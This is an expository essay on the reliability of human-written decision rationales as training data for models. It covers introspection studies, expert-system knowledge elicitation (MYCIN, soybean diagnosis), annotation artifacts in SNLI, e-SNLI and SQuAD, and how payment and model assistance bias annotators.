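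The average correlation between the weights people reported and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Many people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. People found it harder to say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the full combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% for guessing.

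These results could still have come from guesswork about how people generally choose homes. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate answers about that person's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than those of the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people would do no better than observers. The results also surprised decision scientists. A group of 147 had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the people choosing homes.

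The conflict with the older experiments is smaller than it looks. The tables listed every attribute for people to consider, and the instructions told them to notice how they were choosing, whereas nothing drew people's attention to the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an influence when nobody lists it for them, as is usually the case outside the laboratory. A chess clock probably falls between the two, because players look at it often but may not think of it as a reason for a move.

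Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves more introspective weren't reliably more accurate. MIRI wanted unusually introspective authors for its dungeon runs, but these results suggest that asking applicants how introspective they are would be a poor way to find them. It might be better to give applicants a version of the homes task and hire those who do well, though nobody knows whether skill at reporting such choices carries over to writing fiction.

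### Which sources should a developer believe?

These experiments didn't test the seven sources in the opening table directly, but they do suggest where each is likely to go wrong.

| Source | Real causes it probably leaves out | False causes it may contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think-aloud transcript | Habits, and influences the person never noticed | Few, unless the instructions ask for explanations |
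| Player's own annotated game | The clock, fatigue, forgotten calculations | Principles that fit the move, lessons from the result |
| Forum commentary | Anything that isn't visible on the board | Motives guessed from the move |
| Director's commentary track | Forgotten alternatives and passing doubts | Intentions that fit the finished film |
| Design postmortem | Good reasons for choices that turned out badly | Warnings that seem obvious only afterwards |
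| Expert-system interview | Steps that have become automatic | Rules the expert believes in but doesn't follow |
| Paid annotation | Everything known only to the decision-maker | Plausible reasons that played no part |

In the table, truthfulness varies as much within found data as within commissioned data, and neither kind is more truthful overall. Think-aloud transcripts, which are commissioned, are probably the most truthful source, but paid annotations are also commissioned and can contain almost no evidence of why the decision-maker chose as they did. Among found data, a team's decision record is more trustworthy than its postmortem.

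The wording of the request can matter as much as the timing. Much of the talk in Let's Play videos is explanation for an audience, which makes it a Level 3 report even though the player is still deciding. A developer who pays players to annotate their own games could ask "What did you look at, and what worried you?" instead of "Why was this a good move?", which tends to prompt a normative reason. Asking soon after the game, before the player has seen an engine's evaluation, would also help.

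With records that already exist, a developer can't change a factor and see whether the decision changes. But many records of online chess games include clock times, which allow a weaker version of the test. Suppose players who are short of time trade queens more often in similar positions, but hardly any of their notes mention the clock. That would suggest the notes leave out a real cause. This comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment, because players who run short of time may differ from others in other ways.

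### A blind test with invented thoughts

Somebody in the discussion of MIRI's project doubted that they could tell an author's real thoughts from a competent imitation, and proposed a test:

1. Before releasing a dungeon run, the organisers hide the author's thoughts and keep the story.
2. A second team reads the story and writes thoughts that could have led to it.
3. Evaluators try to identify the original thoughts, and the second team earns a reward for fooling them.

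Evaluators who chose correctly between two versions only half the time would be doing no better than guessing. The test would also have left MIRI with a dataset of genuine and invented thoughts about the same decisions. It is unclear whether anyone has run the test. MIRI shut down the Visible Thoughts Project on 31 May 2024.

Another participant pointed out that even if readers couldn't tell original thoughts from invented ones, the two would still differ. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support this point, since their subjects' false explanations sounded reasonable. If evaluators did tell them apart, that result would be hard to interpret too, because they might have recognised the originals by their length or untidiness. The test would be a good measure of whether a developer could filter out invented thoughts by reading them.

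A stricter version would test whether the thoughts help predict later decisions. In MIRI's example, the dungeon master knows that Morven has met a zombie, but the player doesn't. The second team could read the story up to that point and write its own thoughts. New readers could then use either the original thoughts or the second team's to predict what the dungeon master writes over the next 20 steps. If the original thoughts record a plan that the author went on to follow, readers who have them should predict better.

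## What expert-system builders learned from interviewing experts

From the 1970s on, builders of expert systems had to decide how far to rely on specialists' accounts of their own work. They could ask specialists for the rules they followed, or collect cases that specialists had already decided and have a computer find rules to fit them. Model developers face much the same choice between commissioned explanations and bare records of decisions.

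Most expert systems stored their knowledge as production rules, such as "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant." Each rule linked a condition to a conclusion or an action. A separate part of the program worked out which rules applied to a case and chained them together.

Knowledge was easier to add as rules than as program code. The first version of DENDRAL, a chemistry program from Stanford, stored the atomic weight of carbon in a function called WEIGHT, which programmers had to change when they met a new element. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book on a later Stanford system, describes adding chemistry knowledge to DENDRAL as already a bottleneck. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, made the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" a central idea in expert systems. He thought a system's performance depended more on its knowledge than on its reasoning method,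 so the slow part of building one was getting knowledge out of an expert and into a usable form. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) presented case studies of this work under the name "knowledge engineering".

Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that builders usually assumed that the knowledge already existed and that they could find an expert who had it and could put it into words.

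### A rule without its reason

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to use. One of its rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and within three months had written an essay on why this rule was so hard to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

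Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets out the missing reason as a chain:

1. Tetracycline builds up in a child's growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the child's teeth.
3. People don't want blackened teeth, so the discolouration is an undesirable change to the body.
4. The doctor should therefore choose another drug.

MYCIN linked the child's age directly to the advice and left out the steps between them. It could still give correct advice because those steps are the same for every child.

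MYCIN had a way of explaining itself. In one consultation, it asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. It answers a second WHY by saying that this will show whether the patient has received steroids, and a third by saying that steroids are evidence about which organism is causing the infection. Each reply gives the next rule in the chain, but none explains that steroids matter because they weaken the immune system and so let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

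Some of what MYCIN did had no medical reason. It tried rules in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule 543. A language model trained on these consultations could learn the same order, and could probably invent a medical justification for it.

Clancey found that when doctors were asked for the missing reasons, they very often couldn't say why a rule they believed and followed was correct. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they normally went through. He concluded that the rules lacked these reasons because the experts no longer used them in ordinary cases.

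A doctor who explains the tetracycline rule on request is giving a normative reason, perhaps working it out for the first time in years. Learning about tetracycline's effects on bones and teeth would help a model judge an unfamiliar drug, but a model of how doctors prescribe might do better with the rule alone, if that is all most doctors think of.

### Putting the reasons back

Clancey needed the reasons because he was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He identified three kinds of knowledge that the rules left out. Strategy is the plan for what to consider first. Structure is how the field groups its concepts, for example into common and unusual causes of a disease. Support is the justification for an individual rule, such as the facts about tetracycline and teeth.

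He then wrote a program that added explanations to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In a typical bacterial infection, an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program restated each rule's conditions as steps in this process. For example, one rule links alcoholism to a particular bacterium. The added explanation is that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

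This was an early attempt to add reasons to knowledge already on record, and Clancey himself noticed a drawback. Doctors often identify the bacteria first, then work out how they got in and use that causal story to check that everything fits. They don't usually reach a diagnosis by following the infection step by step. The added reasons are sound medicine, but a model trained to write them before a diagnosis would reason in a different order from most doctors.

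Even a false explanation can be useful. Medical students have remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, but it still helps students remember the sign.

Experts sometimes gave reasons in interviews that the rules did not include. One MYCIN rule divides the protein level in spinal fluid into five bands and gives each band separate scores for several types of infection. An expert explained more simply that they thought of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis above 100. Clancey also got the expert to explain that a low level suggests an acute illness and a high one a severe or long-lasting illness, because infection in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production. A developer would learn much more from a transcript of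 that conversation than from the table of scores.

Rules also weren't purely the experts' own, because the computer scientists had helped to formulate new concepts and causal models. In his 1993 notes, Clancey mocks the belief that knowledge engineers were like priests who received the word from experts and passed it on without adding anything. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

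### Soybean disease: asking experts or learning from cases

Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, a reprint of their 1980 paper, compared rules written down from what experts said with rules a computer derived from cases. Both sets of rules were for diagnosing soybean diseases from signs a farmer could see without a laboratory, such as spots on the leaves or mould on the seeds.

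*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes how two sets of diagnostic rules worked in the expert system PLANT/ds. For the first set, plant pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers turned the descriptions into formulas. Each formula weights the significant signs at 0.8 and signs that only confirm the diagnosis at 0.2.

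Take the rule for powdery mildew. The significant signs are that it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The confirming signs are low rainfall and a temperature that is normal or above. Suppose a plant has every sign except low rainfall. Its score is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, mainly because that disease produces mildew on the lower surface. PLANT/ds lists powdery mildew first, and it lists downy mildew as an alternative because it includes any disease that scores within 0.2 of the best one.

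For the second set, the researchers gave a computer program a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed, and it found combinations of signs that separated the diseases. They tested both sets on 340 cases.

| | Experts' rules | Rules derived from cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease anywhere in the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
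| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The cases also came from experts, so the result suggests that the pathologists' diagnoses were a better source of rules than their accounts of how they reached them.

But the experiment can't show that the pathologists' accounts were wrong. Their rules nearly always included the correct disease, and their errors were mostly in how they ranked it. That could happen if every sign the pathologists named was right but the researchers chose poor weights. For each set, the researchers also picked the minimum score and the method of combining signs that worked best. If they used the test cases to make these choices, both results in the first row are probably too high.

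The rules or the data also contained mistakes. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried and failed to reproduce the results from a public copy of the cases. That copy recorded 144 plants as having normal stems and also as having fallen over, apparently because somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards got another version from Michalski, but it wasn't the original test data either.

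Edwards also found that the experts' rule for one leaf disease called for normal or high rainfall, while the rule derived from cases called for normal or low rainfall. The two versions of the data disagreed in the same way. She couldn't tell whether an expert had been mistaken or someone had typed a sign the wrong way round. A recording of the interview might have shown which.

The more accurate rules would also make poor rationales. For example, purple seed stain is a disease that turns soybeans purple, and the rule derived from cases can identify it in two ways. One includes purple seeds, along with details such as normal plant height. The other requires only normal leaves and seeds that are abnormal but normal in size. This was presumably enough to separate the disease from the others in the data, but a pathologist explaining the diagnosis would surely mention the colour. A developer who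 trained a model on such rules might get good diagnoses with explanations that no expert would give.

### Which questions get the most out of an expert?

If asking experts is difficult, choosing the right method might help. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) compared four methods with eight experts in identifying flint tools and eight in identifying pottery.

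| Method | What the expert does | What the interviewer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions | Explanations, mostly general |
| Protocol analysis | Thinks aloud while working on a case | A transcript that someone has to analyse |
| Card sort | Sorts named cards into piles and says how the piles differ | Categories and the features that define them |
| Laddering | Answers repeated questions about examples of a concept and how they differ | A hierarchy of concepts |

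Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) report in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* that protocol analysis was the least efficient method. It eventually captured a large amount of knowledge but took a lot of effort. They also report that artificial exercises such as sorting cards did well compared with more natural methods such as interviews.

This counts against think-aloud recordings only if the developer wants knowledge to put into a program, as these researchers did. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that counting the items in a knowledge base doesn't show whether they amount to a model of how the expert thinks. A card sort can quickly show which features separate two kinds of flint, but it doesn't record a decision that a rationale could explain. Of the methods in the table, think-aloud transcripts take the longest to yield a rule, but they come closest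 to a decision rationale. Software can now do much of the transcription and analysis, as it did for the Game of 24 recordings, so the difference in effort may be smaller than it was.

These trials are also small. Experts are hard to assemble, and many fields have no complete body of knowledge to check their answers against. In one study, experts who were shown their knowledge written as rules produced a different amount of knowledge in later sessions. A later study with three times as many people found no such effect. Some researchers used final-year students instead, because they could recruit more of them and check their answers against what their teachers knew. However, students don't necessarily think like experts.

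Burton and colleagues also tried the methods on people who knew nothing about the field, and they produced plausible knowledge bases using common sense alone. A reviewer who checks only whether commissioned rationales sound reasonable might therefore accept work from people with no expertise.

Sherlock and Rugg (2003), in *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, asked people about the design of web pages, using both laddering and reports that people gave while looking at the pages. They judged that either method alone would probably have missed things. Professional designers and design students had more knowledge, and better organised knowledge, than members of the public, but they rarely referred to the guidelines in the academic literature. A model trained only on published guidelines would therefore give reasons that working designers seldom mention.

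### Asking about one difficult case

The questions in a structured interview are often general, such as "How do you tell these two diseases apart?" Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to ask about a particular event instead. They first used it with fire commanders, who make decisions under pressure and can't stop to think aloud for a researcher. The interviewer goes over the same event several times:

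1. The expert chooses a real incident in which their skill made a difference, and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer and the expert put the events in order and mark the points where the expert made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they were trying to do, and what else they considered.
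4. The interviewer asks what would have happened if something had been different, and what mistakes a beginner might have made.

In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house with a fire in the kitchen. They sprayed water on it, but it didn't die down as he expected. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but in the interview he also recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. A model could learn from the heat, the quiet and the fire's resistance to water, but a rationale of "a sixth sense" would be useless to it.

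The second step also solves much of the pairing problem, because the interviewer attaches each reason to a decision while the expert is there to correct mistakes.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of nurses who cared for premature and seriously ill newborns. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before laboratory tests confirm it, and may call this intuition. When asked about particular babies, the nurses described specific signs they had noticed, including some that weren't in the textbooks of the time. This is good evidence for commissioning interviews, since a developer who relied on the published literature would have missed those signs.

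Hospital records can show whether one of these signs tends to appear before an infection, and is therefore a good reason for concern, but not whether the nurse relied on it that night. By the time of the interviews, she knew the baby had been ill and the lieutenant knew about the basement, so hindsight could have affected both accounts. Still, a heart rate or a skin colour is easier to check than a general principle, and the expert is less likely to have taken it from a textbook.

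### Language models as interviewers

An interview of this kind needs someone who knows which answers to follow up, and that person can talk to only one expert at a time. Language models could remove this limit if they can ask good enough questions.

In a 2025 study, Shen, Singhal and Breaux compared follow-up questions written by GPT-4o with questions written by people, for interviews in which software designers ask people what they need from a new program. With little guidance, the model's questions were no worse than the human ones in clarity, relevance and informativeness. When the researchers gave the model a list of common interviewer mistakes to avoid, its questions were better. This is encouraging, but the study rated only the questions, not the answers they would have drawn out.

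Zuin and colleagues (2025) had a language model question simulated employees of invented companies to piece together what was known about a dataset. Over 864 simulations, it achieved 94.9% recall of the full information, and it could do so even without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. The difficulty in these simulations is finding who knows what. MYCIN's builders had found their experts and still couldn't get the reasons, so the simulations leave out the hardest part of the problem that Stefik and Conway described.

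Anthropic has run model-led interviews on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it reported that its Claude model had interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they used AI in their jobs. About 65% said AI mainly helped them with their work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with Claude had found a nearly even split, 47% to 49%.

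The interviews could be accurate despite the gap, because the two samples included different people and someone may rework the model's output after the conversation ends. The gap might also mean that people describe themselves as more involved than they are. A better interviewer can't fix that, so a developer would need records of what the same people did.

None of these three studies both had a model ask specialists about particular decisions and checked their answers. Researchers could do this by adapting the rental-homes experiment. A language model would interview some participants, a trained person would interview others, and the rest would fill in a plain form. They would then compare how closely each group's reports match its choices.

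### What survives as training material

The cases and rules from this period are much easier to obtain than the conversations behind them. *Soybean (Large)* (1988), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, contains 307 of the soybean cases, with 35 features for each plant, and is free to reuse. The cases include diagnoses but no reasons, and their values are stored as numbers, so a developer would need the key to turn them into text. This is a version of the data in which Edwards found contradictions, so it also needs checking.

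Chapters of the MYCIN book are online, including *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. They contain sample rules, excerpts from consultations and discussions of how the builders chose to represent medical knowledge. The discussions are probably the best training material of the three, because they explain real design decisions and often describe what went wrong with earlier versions. However, those decisions are mostly about building a program and only occasionally about treating a patient.

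Stanford Libraries has also digitised papers that Feigenbaum collected, including the report *Knowledge Engineering* (1984). Such archives may contain interview notes, but a developer would have to search them document by document and get permission to use what they found.

No public collection of the original interviews with MYCIN's doctors or the soybean pathologists seems to exist. Builders wanted the rules, and once they had written them, they had little reason to keep a transcript. In the new model-led interviews, the software produces a transcript automatically. With participants' consent, Anthropic has published more transcripts from its interviews than the Nottingham researchers could have collected by hand, though these record people's opinions about AI more often than their reasons for a particular decision.

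## How each source biases the reasons it contains

Builders of expert systems asked experts for rules, so the experts gave rules, often without the reasons behind them. Other settings also affect how people explain their decisions, and some affect the decisions themselves.

A chess player who annotates last month's game has already made the moves, so writing for a website can change only the explanation. In MIRI's dungeon runs, the pay, the format and the instructions could change both the story and the reasons for it. Found data have less of this problem but more selection bias, because people choose which decisions to explain and publishers choose which explanations to print.

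The best evidence on commissioned data comes from language datasets of the 2010s. Most contain labels or questions rather than rationales, but researchers have studied their faults more closely than those of any rationale dataset.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and wrote three sentences about it, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. The guidelines gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with these three hypotheses:

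- "There are animals outdoors" (true, or "entailment")
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true, or "neutral")
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false, or "contradiction")

A model trained on SNLI has to choose which of the three labels describes how a caption relates to a hypothesis, so it should need to read both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

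The classifier could do this because workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. "Nobody" is a strong sign of a contradiction because a worker who needs a false sentence about a photograph of people can write that nobody is there. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, workers often added a purpose, as the guidelines did with the stick. To write a true sentence, they often made the caption vaguer or removed words from it, so true sentences tend to be short.

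Gururangan and colleagues found these words with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

PMI is zero when a word is equally common under every label. Suppose a third of hypotheses are contradictions, 1% of hypotheses contain a certain word, and 90% of the hypotheses containing that word are contradictions. The PMI between the word and the contradiction label is then log(0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333)), or about 1. A developer could use the same formula to find words that annotators use mainly when they explain bad chess moves.

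The artifacts also made models look better than they were. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on the SNLI test set. It scored 93.4% on the examples that the classifier had labelled correctly without seeing the caption, and 72.7% on the rest.

Each hypothesis the workers wrote can be correct, and the bias appears only when thousands of hypotheses use the same few tricks. A reviewer who reads commissioned rationales one at a time could therefore approve every one and still miss the bias.

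### Explanations that follow a template

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) paid crowdworkers to explain SNLI's labels. The workers saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation using some of them. In one pair, the caption describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using your hands. Other people had chosen the labels, so the workers were explaining decisions they hadn't made.

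The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or merely copied a sentence. Many workers still used templates such as "Just because [caption] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair and so doesn't explain why a particular pair is neutral. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, Camburu and colleagues compiled 56 such templates and searched for explanations within ten edits of one. They had workers redo the matches, which made up 11% of the dataset.

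Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.62% in a sample of 1,000 explanations, and 19.55% for entailment. Workers often gave only one point when a hypothesis needed several to justify it, which the researchers attribute partly to the incentive to write less.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists patterns that cover most of the explanations written for SNLI, such as "X is a type of Y" for entailment, and describes them as a natural consequence of the task and the dataset. The instructions didn't ask for templates. A classifier that saw only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time.

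That figure reflects more than the artifact, because a good explanation should point to its conclusion. But "A woman is a person" could explain why "A person is in the park" is true or why "There is no person in the park" is false. So if a classifier can nearly always predict the label from the explanation, it is probably relying partly on the wording.

Explanations also appear harder to fake than labels. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone, without the caption. Only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, while a similar model guessed 66 of the 100 labels correctly. A model can pick up the style of an explanation from artifacts, but it usually needs the caption to get the content right.

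### People copy the examples they are given

SNLI's guidelines contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the five words most closely linked to entailment. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of copying, which they call instruction bias, in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers, then counted how often it appeared in what the workers wrote.

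On average, 73% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared a pattern, which also appeared in about 60% of the collected data. In a dataset about how long events last, every example began "How long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, though there are many other ways to ask, such as "What is the duration of". When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the patterns became much rarer.

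Giving workers more examples didn't necessarily help. The five datasets where the pattern was more common in the workers' writing than in the instructions had relatively many examples. The variety of the examples probably matters more than their number.

Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. Small models scored 55.9 on new questions of the same kind and 42.2 on others. Larger models scored 54.5 and 50. When the training data included both kinds of question, the gaps shrank to about 7% for small models and 3% for larger ones. All these models are tiny by current standards, so a modern model may lose less accuracy, but one trained to write as the annotators did would still learn the pattern.

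MIRI's potential authors all saw the same sample run. If the dungeon master in that run worked out what each character knew before writing a line, many authors might have done the same, and a researcher could have mistaken this for how dungeon masters usually think.

### Models learn who wrote what

In many commissioned datasets, a few workers write most of the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models learn those workers' habits, using MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets.

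Adding the writer's identity to each example raised a model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 52.2% to 56.4%, although knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help anyone answer it. Accuracy on two other datasets rose by less than two points. A model could also often identify the most prolific writers from their text alone. It identified the top OpenBookQA writer, who had produced 24% of the examples, with an F1 score of 0.8.

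Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples by writers whose work it hadn't trained on. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

Those writers might have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues ran a similar test on the most prolific writers and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's examples into the training data. In the two question-answering datasets, accuracy on the rest of that person's questions soon rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed examples of that person's writing. Accuracy on MultiNLI changed little, perhaps because it has 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

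If ten authors had written all of MIRI's 100 dungeon runs, a model might have learned those ten people's habits instead of how dungeon masters think in general. Found data can have the same problem. All the narration in Agadmator-2K comes from one YouTube host, and the chess textbook corpus comes from one book by Edward Lasker. GameKnot probably has much less of this problem because it has many members.

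### Asking when you already know the answer

Annotators wrote the questions in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph and the answer within it. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki et al.) points out that these annotators often reused part of the paragraph in the question. Its dataset instead uses real Google searches by people who wanted to know something.

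A typical Natural Questions entry is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" By contrast, one SQuAD question asks which AAA club, other than the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide", which people would ask only with the paragraph in front of them.

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, showed that word overlap between questions and passages affects which system looks best. They compared keyword search with a model trained to find relevant passages by meaning. Keyword search did better on SQuAD, where the overlap is high. On three datasets of real searches, the share of correct answers was 6 to 19 percentage points higher with the trained model.

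Natural Questions is also biased. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only searches that were at least eight words long, had been made by several people, and returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results. Their filters also missed many "how to" questions. Lee and colleagues add that annotators have to find answers with a search tool, which favours answers the tool is good at finding, but they consider the hints in SQuAD's questions a worse problem.

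A developer can commission questions without showing annotators the answer. For *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), a dataset in 11 languages, annotators saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked anything it made them curious about. An opening like "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The resulting questions are often vague, as real ones are; "What is sugar made from?", for example, could be about chemistry or about plants.

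The writer's knowledge seems to matter more here than whether the data are found or commissioned, and something similar probably applies to rationales. An annotator who can see which move the player chose will tend to mention the facts that favour it, as SQuAD's annotators reused words from the paragraph. A player who hasn't chosen yet is more likely to mention facts that turn out not to matter.

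### Would anyone do this outside a dataset?

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, criticise datasets for systems that people control with ordinary language, such as voice assistants. They list five common ways in which these datasets depart from real use:

- A program generates the language.
- The task is artificial.
- The people who supply the data aren't the people who would use the system.
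- The instructions give people a script or put ideas in their heads.
- Each conversation ends after one turn.

One cited example of collecting data from the wrong people is VQA, a dataset of more than 750,000 questions about images. Its creators partly hoped to help blind people, but they collected the questions from sighted crowdworkers and told them to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. A blind person may want to know what is in a tin, but a worker trying to stump a robot is unlikely to ask such an easy question.

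de Vries and colleagues recommend starting with people who need help with a task and recording how they go about it. A hidden human plays the part of the system that doesn't exist yet. They note the traditional argument for keeping the human hidden, which is that people speak differently to a machine. After training, the developer should test the system on the same kind of people.

For rationales, this would mean recruiting people who already make the decision and changing as little as possible about how they make it. Asking crowdworkers to explain strangers' chess moves does badly by this standard. MIRI's project does better, because people already play text adventures, and de Vries and colleagues accept that a popular game can be a good setting. But the project asks dungeon masters to write 250 words of thoughts before every 50 words of story, which they don't normally do.

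Realistic studies tend to be small. The careful studies of the 1970s to 1990s that de Vries and colleagues admire mostly produced tens to hundreds of utterances. De Vries and colleagues also think artificial tasks can be useful for developing new methods, as long as nobody treats a small improvement on one as progress towards a useful product.

### What payment changes

The 1973 drawing experiment that Santy and colleagues cite illustrates what psychologists call the overjustification effect. The children who had expected a reward later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others. A common explanation is that a child who draws for a reward comes to see the reward as the reason for drawing.

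This is a reason to be cautious about paying people who already annotate games for pleasure. If GameKnot paid its members for a month and then stopped, some might write less than before. The experiment is much less relevant to crowdworkers, who probably had no interest in explaining strangers' chess moves to begin with.

Studies of annotators give more direct evidence. Beck (2025) reviews this research in *Improving Annotation Quality* and reports that higher pay attracts more work but doesn't necessarily improve it. Bonuses for good work have had mixed results. Paying by the item encourages people to rush, while paying by the hour encourages them to take longer than they need. In one experiment, workers who were told that their labels would help medical research did more and better work.

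Payment also gives people a reason to misrepresent themselves. In another study that Beck reviews, about twice as many people said they had an autistic child when a paid task required it. A developer who wants rationales from strong chess players should check their ratings instead of asking how good they are.

Workers may also write what they think the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who hide their own judgment because a client can refuse to pay for unexpected answers. This is a particular problem for rationales, because true reasons can look like poor work. A paid chess player whose real reason was "I was tired and the move looked safe" might write about pawn structure instead, expecting the client to reject the real reason.

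Long sessions have a small effect too. In one of Beck's own experiments, people became slightly less likely to label posts as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

### When the annotator is a language model

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowdworkers to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. They based the estimate on a classifier for model-written text and records of the workers' keystrokes. Models have improved a lot since then, so their use is probably harder to detect from text alone today. The share of workers who use them may also have changed.

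A rationale that a worker gets from a language model is worse than a paid onlooker's guess, because the developer pays human rates for text a program could have produced for almost nothing. It doesn't avoid annotation artifacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the caption-blind test on hypotheses from three language models, and classifiers could again predict the labels. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests the models produce similar artifacts.

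Some developers openly have a model write the annotation and pay a person to check it. Munir and colleagues warn that the person's judgment then tends to stay close to the model's suggestion. In an experiment by Beck, people were less likely to correct a suggested answer when they had to supply the right one. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Suppose a program shows players a model's fluent explanation of each of their old moves and asks them to edit anything that's wrong. Many would probably approve an explanation they would never have written, and some might come to believe it. This problem could be worse for written reasons than for numbers, because a rationale takes more effort to correct. Asking players to write their own explanation before they see the model's would avoid it.

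### What people don't bother to write

Found data have a different weakness, which researchers call reporting bias. People write about what is unusual or important and rarely mention that grass is green, so how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how often it occurs in life. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013). Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but the news mentions plane crashes far more often.

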